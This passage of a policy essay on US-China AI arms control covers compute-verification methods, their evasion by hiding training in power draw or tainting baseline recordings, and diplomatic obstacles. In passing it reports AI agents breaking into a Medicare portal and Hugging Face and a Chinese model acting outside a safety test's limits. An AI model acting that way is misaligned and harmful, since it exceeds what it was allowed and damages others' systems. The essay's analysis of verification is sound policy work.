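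Undeclared chips are the third weakness. Even a registry that covered 99.9% of the world's 20.2 million chips would miss about 20,000. If one country had all of these and they were all like the chip in the example, it could finish a forbidden run in under five months.

The country would still have to hide the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellites can usually pick out a site with 10,000 H100-class chips, because it uses about ten megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or a supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container.

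These sizes matter when negotiators choose the cap. Scher and colleagues would set it at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the cap in the example. This lower cap would rule out more dangerous models and leave more margin for improvements in algorithms. But a developer could exceed it in 290 days with little more than 100 chips, so inspectors would be looking for a container instead of a large industrial site.

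### What the first sensors can detect

Even at a known site, inspectors have to tell forbidden training from permitted work, such as running a finished model for customers. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a prototype monitor that uses a sensor clamped to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip. Software learned the pattern of the current during permitted work, then raised an alarm when the pattern changed. Kimpson hid 188 short bursts of training among the permitted work. The monitor caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours.

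Earlier detectors were trained on examples of both permitted and forbidden work. They were right about 97% or 98% of the time in ordinary tests, but one caught only 43% of training under a disguise that was not among its examples. Kimpson's monitor avoids that problem because it needs no examples of cheating, but it does need a recording of only permitted work. When he slipped 90 seconds of training into about 28 minutes of the recordings that set its alarm level, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to control the chip completely while they made the recording. The experiment also used one chip and a very small model, whereas a real data centre runs thousands of chips.

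Training at that scale may be easier to notice in one respect, because the chips work in step and their power use rises and falls together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that an external power meter can detect this pattern when an operator hides training among permitted work. Over a long run, the method caught most attempts within a day.

It is harder to tell how much computing took place. A chip uses less electricity per operation when it works with less precise numbers. An operator can therefore do its declared work at lower precision, use the saved electricity for secret work, and show inspectors a normal total. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that a power meter alone sets only a weak limit on hidden computing. The limit became much tighter when inspectors could also re-run the declared work and see how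 much electricity it should have used. Power meters are therefore most useful alongside training records.

### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

Giving inspectors more access makes it easier for them to steal secrets. To prove that a training run followed the rules, a company might have to show them its code, its data and the model itself. Governments have even more to hide if their armed forces or intelligence agencies use the same data centres. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment so that they can admit inspectors later.

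They also suggest that rivals jointly build and guard a neutral data centre, where computers could examine secret material without showing it to anyone. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that could supply the evidence:

1. The device sits on the cables that connect an AI data centre to the outside world and makes a hash of everything that passes through.
2. The inspectors receive the hashes, which reveal nothing about the contents.
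3. Later they pick some hashes at random, and the company sends the matching data to the neutral data centre.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the hashes, repeat the work and check it against the agreed rules.
5. The inspectors learn only whether the company passed.

The company can watch the same optical fibre as the inspectors and confirm that only hashes are leaving. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other made.

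So far this is only a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, which is cheap for arms control. The device would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the data centre unnoticed, but it would not stop the work itself. Somebody would still have to make sure no other cable or radio link left the building. Repeating AI computations exactly is also difficult, because the same model can give slightly different results each time it runs. The neutral data centre would also be a very attractive target for spies, including those of the countries that built it.

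### Which safety research rivals can share

Both sides would trust these tools more if they developed them together, but joint research can leak secrets. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025) looked for areas where the risks of cooperating are low. They asked whether cooperation would speed up AI development everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a rival the chance to do damage, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in a shared tool.

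| Area | Example of joint work | Main danger | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm how much computing a run used | Inspectors learn about a rival's hardware, or someone plants a flaw that hides cheating | Easier |
| Shared procedures | A common definition of an AI incident | Countries bend the standards to favour their own companies | Easier |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing centre for safety research | A rival uses it to build harmful systems | Harder |
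| Evaluations | Tests of a model's hacking ability | Testers reveal national secrets, or ways to get more out of a model | Harder |

Bucknall and colleagues did not rank the areas in more detail than this. They rate verification favorably mainly because it confirms claims a developer has already made and seldom reveals anything new about a model. They recommend developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make sabotage harder to hide.

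Testing ranks in the harder group, which is awkward for the talks between Washington and Beijing because Bessent said the two sides would discuss how they test advanced models. But the narrow exchange that Singer proposed, on how to organise tests, would be closer to writing shared procedures.

Bucknall and colleagues all worked at Western institutions, and Chinese researchers might judge the dangers differently. In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which runs the IDAIS meetings, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers on how the two countries could check each other's promises. It discusses how to turn broad goals into checkable claims, and concludes that practical arrangements will need more testing and contact with both governments and industry.

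### Can partial checks deter cheating?

Sceptics doubt that any of this would stop a determined government. Models are easy to copy, and a limit on training would not affect those that already exist. A country with 100,000 chips in declared data centres could also expel the inspectors and finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, before other governments had agreed on a response. Fujimoto and Benz, who want AI researchers to help lead work on arms control, concede that it may be too early for formal limits, since countries are still deciding what they want from military AI. They see confidence-building measures as a way to start.

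Because of the copying problem, chip inspections are better suited to slowing down the next model. The speed problem is less serious than it appears, because expelling the inspectors would itself warn other countries. To cheat without giving that warning, a country would have to use hidden chips, and a site small enough to escape satellites would be slow. With 1,000 chips, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take almost eight years. Better algorithms would shorten this, and a country could link several small sites, but each extra site would need more staff and chips and would increase the risk of discovery.

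Incomplete checks can still deter cheating. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if a company falsified one record in a thousand, inspectors who picked 3,200 records at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Weak methods can also be effective in combination. If each of Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, and the layers were independent, together they would have an 88% chance of exposing it. In practice the layers would not be fully independent, since a government that can silence whistleblowers can also coach the people inspectors interview. Ansari argues that equipment only needs to reveal tampering, as IAEA seals do, not prevent it.

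Whether the risk of exposure deters a government depends on what it could gain by cheating and what would happen if it were caught. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze detection but not the response to it. A government that expected a decisive advantage from one secret model might accept a high risk of exposure. Partial checks therefore suit agreements that offer little reward for cheating, such as a promise to test models before release, better than they suit a ban on building the most powerful systems.

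## Obstacles: expertise, secrecy, law and rivalry

Power meters and inspectors can supply evidence about a rival's AI, but someone in government has to understand the evidence, be allowed to share it and want to act on it. Every channel between technologists and diplomats runs into these difficulties. Training and better rules can ease some of them, but rivalry between governments is much harder to deal with.

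### Technical staff in foreign ministries

Foreign ministries mostly recruit generalists and move them every few years, so an official who has learned how developers test models may soon be working on fisheries. AI companies also pay far more than governments.

Denmark responded in 2017 by appointing the first tech ambassador, a diplomat who deals with technology companies much as other ambassadors deal with governments. The Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador says in *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy* that its staff work in Copenhagen and Silicon Valley and include technology and security specialists. The first ambassador, Casper Klynge, told the Mountain View Voice (2018), a local newspaper, that some companies had been "very, very difficult to get access to". Access later improved. Ittelson and Rauchbauer (2023) interviewed 37 diplomats and company staff for *Tech diplomacy practice in the San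 Francisco Bay Area*, and companies praised Denmark for giving them a single person to call. More than 20 countries have since appointed technology ambassadors, according to ASERI (2025), a graduate school in Milan.

The ambassadors' achievements are harder to judge. *KPI 6*, from the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, reports about 20 cables and analyses a year, twice the target. The office's *KPI 4* mentions a quantum computing firm that opened offices in Copenhagen after meeting a Danish minister, and its *Security* page lists a visit to Silicon Valley by NATO allies. These figures and examples are the office's own and have little to do with catastrophic AI risk. Denmark's 2021 strategy for tech diplomacy used the term "artificial intelligence" once in about 4,000 words, although the office now lists AI governance among its daily subjects.

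Ittelson and Rauchbauer also heard complaints that some tech diplomats had little say in policy at home and no route to the officials who made it. They heard too that companies struggled to find the right person in a government, and that diplomats had the same trouble with companies, which reorganised without notice.

Two events in 2026 tested these arrangements. In June, when the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, allied governments asked what this meant for their citizens and companies, according to the newsletter *Frontier AI Access Restrictions Become a Global Policy Issue*. EU cybersecurity officials met Anthropic, but good relations with the company could not settle the matter because the decision belonged to the US government. In the Medicare breach, a more direct test, OpenAI sent its warning to an address for public tip-offs, even though Australia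 and Denmark lead the global network of cyber and tech ambassadors. An ambassador's contacts help little in an emergency if the company's security team doesn't know about them.

Scientists on loan to governments have a better record, at least when they have a specific task. The seismologists whom governments appointed to the Group of Scientific Experts worked on one problem for twenty years and had a tested network ready for the negotiators. General placements are harder to judge, because it is difficult to trace particular decisions to the scientists involved. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in US government offices since 1973, giving many officials a colleague who can read a technical paper. A further complication with AI is that many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them. The White House removed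 the head of its own testing centre after four days for that reason.

Training programmes can reach more people at less cost. A short course can teach an official which questions to ask about a test result, but probably not how to judge a disputed answer. Organisers can count graduates, but there is little evidence yet on whether those graduates handle a crisis better. A small ministry might gain more from one technical adviser who knows the staff of a testing institute and can reach the minister quickly.

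### Words with two meanings

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. A Chinese official who talks about AI *anquan* might mean that models should be reliable, that hackers should not be able to steal them, or that they should not threaten the state. An interpreter has to choose "safety" or "security" and may choose the wrong one.

English speakers have a similar problem. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025 to signal more attention to crime and national security, but much of its testing continued.

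| Term | One meaning | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | To many AI researchers, preventing any severe harm from a model, including misuse | To a nuclear engineer, preventing accidents |
| Security | To a developer, keeping thieves and hackers away from a model | To a foreign ministry, protecting the state |
| Controllable | People can correct an AI system or switch it off | The government can supervise a technology, and no foreign supplier can cut it off |
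| Loss of control | An AI system operates outside anyone's control | The public loses its say over the companies that build AI |

The second meaning of "controllable" has already caused a trade dispute. In 2014 Chinese regulators told banks to buy more "secure and controllable" technology. American suppliers feared they would have to hand over their source code, and China suspended the rules the following year.

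When Ebner and colleagues interviewed experts for their Geneva project, several used "loss of control" to mean the power of a few companies over the direction of AI. The project's survey also asked respondents to rank loss of control alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. A respondent thinking of the companies' power was therefore ranking a different danger from one thinking of a runaway agent.

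The glossary from the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue deals with differences in terminology by printing each government's definitions side by side. Negotiators could also compare cases, for example by asking both delegations whether the Hugging Face break-in was a loss of control, a security breach or an accident, and whether it called for a warning. People who would argue for months about a definition may agree about most cases, and where they don't, they will know what they disagree about.

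### Secrecy

Companies keep their methods secret from competitors, and governments classify information that could help an enemy. Both fear that explaining a danger will show a rival how to build something powerful. These are good reasons for some secrecy, but secrecy leaves diplomats negotiating about systems they can't examine.

Chinese secrecy is as much of an obstacle as American secrecy. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to a model's weights or training. This position would rule out some inspections that researchers have proposed, though perhaps not devices that reveal only whether a company passed.

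Secrecy also prevents people from learning from near misses. The public knows about the false report on the Chinese ship only because four people talked to CNN. Pilots can read reports filed by other pilots who nearly caused a crash, but analysts in other countries' armed forces have no such account of how a chatbot misidentified a cargo.

The US government already has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws that aren't publicly known. When an agency learns of one, officials from several departments weigh its value for spying against the harm it could do if someone else found it. The State Department takes part, so at least one participant is responsible for relations with other countries. The government could use a similar procedure for dangerous findings that AI companies report, with a deadline for telling allies and, where the danger is shared, rivals. But outsiders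 rarely learn how officials reached a decision, so foreign governments would have to trust that the procedure was fair.

### Competition law

American competition law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who win a case can collect three times their losses. AI companies are unlikely to harm customers by warning each other about a jailbreak, but agreeing to release models more slowly gives customers less for their money. That is the kind of harm the law exists to prevent, even if the motive is safety.

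Antitrust risk makes company lawyers cautious. Employees of leading developers often say in private that their lawyers' concerns are a central reason the companies don't cooperate more, according to Just Security, an online law journal. In late 2024 the two US federal competition agencies withdrew guidelines that had helped competitors judge which joint projects were lawful. The agencies later set an April 2026 deadline for suggestions on new guidance, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) reported.

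The lawyers' fears soon came true. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Four consumers then sued, claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI had illegally coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). Amodei had written that coordinating the pace would need a waiver from competition law, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Similar public statements do not prove an agreement, but the case gives lawyers a reason to tell executives to stop talking about a slowdown.

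The companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. Lawyers still disagree about whether any exemption is necessary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) describes a debate over whether existing law can already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion.

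A more modest proposal, a bill from July 2026, would clarify how competition law applies when companies share information about the risks of frontier models, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) page *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). AIP lists co-sponsors from both parties for the House version. In 2015, Congress gave similar protection to companies that share information about cyber threats.

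Protecting warnings is better because it supports the cooperation diplomats need most and gives companies little chance to collude. A coordinated slowdown might also be justified, but a government should order or supervise it so that someone accountable to voters decides how long it lasts and who has to comply. Even a generous American law would cover only American cases, and companies would still have to satisfy competition authorities in Brussels and elsewhere.

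### Export rules and visas

Under American export rules, explaining certain technologies to a foreign citizen counts as exporting them to that person's country, even if the conversation takes place in California. The rules exempt published research, so scientists can discuss one another's papers, but a detailed talk about unpublished work may need a licence.

Often the scientists can't meet at all. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions it links to China's military. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers not to visit the United States. The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, opened a second site in Mexico City that year, partly because so many people had trouble getting American visas. A few dozen senior people can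 still meet at dialogues in Singapore or Switzerland, but younger researchers, who do much of the technical work, lose the chance to get to know each other.

The United States could make an exception to its trade restrictions for AI safety tests and incident reports, as it did for work on technical standards. After it put the Chinese company Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, American engineers were unsure whether they could still sit with Huawei's staff on committees that set technical standards. Some stayed away, which gave Huawei more influence. In 2020 the Department of Commerce changed the rules to let American companies share certain technology with Huawei for standards work. A similar exception for AI safety would make it easier to include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is on the same blacklist.

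### Advice from companies that profit

Companies received the lowest marks for trustworthiness and openness in Ebner and colleagues' survey. Few company employees took part, so the sample may have been biased against companies. Ebner and colleagues reply that equally few academics took part, yet academics received the highest marks and rated themselves lower than others rated them. This is a fair argument, but with so few people in each group, it doesn't rule out bias.

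The distrust arises because a company that advises on AI rules may gain from rules that burden its competitors and lose from rules that delay its next product. People also move between government and industry. Klynge, Denmark's first tech ambassador, left in 2020 to run Microsoft's relations with European governments.

Governments can't do without the companies, because the companies know so much more. Wilkinson and colleagues note that Britain gave its AI institute £100 million for its first two years, less than the major AI developers spend in a week. Leaving an industry out is also risky, as the drug companies' opposition to biological inspections showed.

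Officials can ask whether outsiders can check a company's claim and whether acting on it would cost the company anything. Anthropic's statements about Mythos did fairly well on both counts, because Britain's institute tested the model and Anthropic gave up sales by restricting it. The request for a broad exemption from competition law did worse, because the companies would have benefited from it whether or not the danger was real. But a self-interested company can still be right about the danger, so officials should investigate its warning rather than ignore it.

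The remedy the Geneva experts favoured most was requiring companies to be more open with the public. Their next choices were shared technical standards and an independent oversight body. All three would reduce reliance on companies' good intentions.

### Months for models, years for treaties

The United States and China held the first meeting of their AI dialogue about 18 weeks after announcing it. In that time, Anthropic released Fable 5, withdrew it on government orders and then restored it. Over the same period, one OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal and hundreds more attacked Hugging Face. A delegation that prepared its briefing in May would have had to redo it in September.

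Even specialists have trouble keeping up. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations said at a panel that month that the AI agents she uses to select her news could no longer handle the volume (Hendrix, 2026, *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*).

Diplomats have dealt with changing problems before by separating the parts of an agreement that should last from the parts that will need updating. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, lets its members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers. If they can't reach consensus, a large majority can decide, and the change binds every member without new ratification. An AI agreement could similarly fix the duty to test models and report incidents, and leave the list of tests or a cap on computing to a technical committee that meets several times a year. The main difficulty is persuading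 governments to accept rules they haven't seen yet. They accepted this for ozone partly because chemical companies were developing substitutes, whereas a more powerful AI model has no obvious substitute.

### Countries outside the main talks

The United Nations' *Rethinking Foreign Policy* argues that the poorest countries lack meaningful influence over how others govern and use technology, and urges them to take up tech diplomacy. Tech diplomacy is expensive, however, and most of the 63 government institutions with a presence in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2023 were European.

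Excluding countries from negotiations is unfair and weakens the resulting agreement. People in any country can use a downloaded model, and a government that had no part in writing a rule has less reason to enforce it. After the 2008 financial crisis, rich countries rewrote much of the world's banking regulation, and Wilkinson and colleagues observe that many poorer countries affected by the crisis had little say in the result.

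Countries in regional groups can share the cost of experts and have more influence together. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, but Latin America has no equivalent. When Ebner and colleagues asked experts there which institution should lead a regional strategy, they split almost evenly between a UN economic commission and the trade bloc Mercosur. More than half of the experts put the chance of common AI standards within two or three years at two out of five.

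A regional group could also share a technical attaché, who would represent a dozen countries to the AI companies. This would cost each country little, but members that wanted different things from the companies would need to agree on the attaché's instructions.

### What the Geneva experts thought

Ebner and colleagues' project is one of the few to ask people who work on AI governance which of these obstacles matter most. The researchers, master's students at the Graduate Institute working with an outside partner, combined a survey, interviews and a review of earlier research. Of the 17 people who answered the general survey, 12 described themselves as advisers. The respondents included diplomats, technical experts, academics, and staff of companies, international organisations and civil society groups.

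When asked what most limited their ability to prepare for AI risks, survey respondents most often chose a lack of political priority, closely followed by a lack of legal authority and a lack of money. Of the responses about barriers to cooperation, 67% mentioned conflicting interests, especially between companies and governments. Respondents also repeatedly mentioned the speed of AI and the lack of technical knowledge. The study's summary, however, lists a lack of technical knowledge among the main barriers and leaves out money.

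Training diplomats is useful, but the ranking suggests it would not remove the biggest obstacle. A minister who doesn't care about AI risk will not act on a well-informed briefing. The data can't support much more than that, because with 17 respondents, one person changes a result by about six percentage points. Many respondents also skipped the open questions, most were men, and several African experts did not reply or cancelled their interviews.

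The experts thought governments could most easily cooperate on training, incident reporting and common categories of risk, and least easily on sharing computing power or details of advanced models. They have been partly right. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel in September 2026, and the United States tightened its chip rules two months later. But the channel still has no agreed threshold, so the two governments lack the common categories that the experts thought equally feasible. Companies have also shown unreleased models to friendly governments, which suggests sharing details is difficult mainly between rivals.

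The project recommends informal diplomacy, but a third of respondents in the Latin American part of the survey rated its effectiveness at two out of five, and another ninth rated it at one. An interviewee from the region was more positive, saying that such talks had improved details of regulation that officials might have overlooked.

### Is a national lead the best protection?

These obstacles reflect a disagreement about whether countries should want to cooperate with their rivals on AI at all. President Trump expressed one side when he wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, he also wrote that his leadership and his power to regulate were enough protection against the dangers.

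Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out a more careful version of this view in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead could slow down at the most dangerous moment to make its systems safe and still be ahead, while a country only weeks ahead could not. The leader could also use its stronger models to repair its defences before attackers had comparable models, and it would not have to trust promises that nobody can yet verify.

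The Mythos release supports the point about defence. Because an American company had the model first, it could give selected organisations time to fix their software. If a Chinese company had released the same model for anyone to download, attackers would have had it as soon as defenders did.

Other events of 2026 are also reasons not to rely on a lead over China. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal belonged to a leading American company, and the false report about the Chinese ship came from the American military. Being ahead of China prevented none of this, and may have exposed Americans to the problems first. A lead also doesn't stop adversaries from using a country's own models. In September, Hendrix read the panel a headline in which Anthropic said that Iran had used its model to target US Navy warships.

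The argument also depends on the leader using some of its lead for safety. When the heads of several American companies asked to slow down, the administration refused because it was in a race. If the leader never considers its lead large enough to slow down, the lead can't provide the protection that Aschenbrenner had in mind. China could use the same reasoning to justify racing harder.

### Do rivals share enough of an interest?

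The opposing view is that neither country would gain from a catastrophe, so both should want to prevent one. In his German Marshall Fund article, Dylan Welch had low expectations of the September summit but thought the two governments should start building channels they would need later. He noted that Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had also acted outside the limits of a safety test. Chinese developers evidently face some of the same problems as American ones.

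A shared interest in avoiding disaster may still not be enough. If each government would rather see both sides slow down than win the race, and races only because it fears being left behind, it mainly needs reassurance that the other will slow down too. Talks, visits and modest checks can provide much of that reassurance. But if each would keep racing even if it were sure the other had stopped, reassurance would make matters worse by showing each side that it could get ahead. An agreement would then need strong verification and a penalty for cheating.

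Which of these describes the United States and China probably depends on the risk. Neither country gains if a terrorist builds a biological weapon or a false alarm starts a war, and they have at least begun to talk about these risks. But in September both governments opposed the companies' calls to slow AI development, which looked more like the second case. The shared-interest argument therefore justifies warning lines and exchanges about testing, but it doesn't yet support a limit on training.

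### Waiting for a crisis, with a text ready

Wilkinson and colleagues think that strong agreements may become possible only after a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing have become too serious. They want governments to prepare for such a crisis, because leaders under pressure tend to use whatever plans and institutions already exist.

They base this on three earlier crises. The financial crisis of 2008 led to stricter rules for banks and a stronger international board to watch over them. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day, including many in British hospitals. A security researcher stopped it by registering a web address. The attack led to reforms in Britain but few new international arrangements. Covid-19 killed many millions of people but led to only a weak agreement on future pandemics.

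They use these cases to derive four conditions that make a crisis more likely to lead to lasting rules. The table also applies these conditions to the Hugging Face break-in.

| Condition | Financial crisis | Covid-19 | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what went wrong | Mostly | No, the origin is still in dispute | Only after weeks of investigation |
| The major powers suffer alike | Yes | All suffered, but they blamed one another | No, the known damage was mostly to companies |
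| Experts have accepted authority | Yes, in central banks and finance ministries | Politicians often disputed it | Partly, since METR could investigate |
| Institutions are ready to act | Yes | Weak ones | Hardly any between governments |

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties in advance, with fixed core duties and separate modules that negotiators can choose to suit the emergency. They cite an American-led proposal to gradually reduce the use of a group of gases under the Montreal Protocol, which was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it in Kigali in 2016. The nuclear accident convention is an even closer precedent. Governments completed it within five months of Chernobyl, partly because the IAEA had published guidelines on reporting such accidents in 1985.

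Having a draft treaty ready does not guarantee agreement, even after a disaster. The bombing of Hiroshima shocked the world, and within eight months Acheson's committee had a detailed plan for controlling the bomb, but the United States and the Soviet Union wanted different things. A crisis could also make cooperation harder. If an AI agent from one country shut down another's power grid, the victim might retaliate before anyone considered a draft treaty. Some of the harms that people fear most would be irreversible, so there might be no second chance to write better rules.

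Rules written in an emergency can also be bad. Wilkinson and colleagues propose giving testing institutes a formal role in a crisis and letting governments define emergency powers in advance, subject to democratic control. Ebner and colleagues cite researchers who warn that exceptional measures tend to become permanent, which is a reason to give any such powers an expiry date.

The claim that only a crisis will bring about strong agreements looks partly right at the end of 2026. When Chatham House published the paper making that claim in March, the United States and China had no official talks on AI. By late September, after a summer of alarming incidents that fell well short of a catastrophe, they had a dialogue and a plan for a warning line. Smaller shocks were therefore enough for modest steps, but they have not produced a binding international limit on any AI system.

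Drafting takes little effort and is useful whether or not the crisis comes. Diplomats and engineers could start with an agreement on notifying other countries of AI incidents, because both governments have already accepted the principle and the drafters could model it on the nuclear convention. They would have to settle what counts as an incident, who must report it and whom to call, and the answers would help the people who staff the new warning line even if no government signed the treaty.
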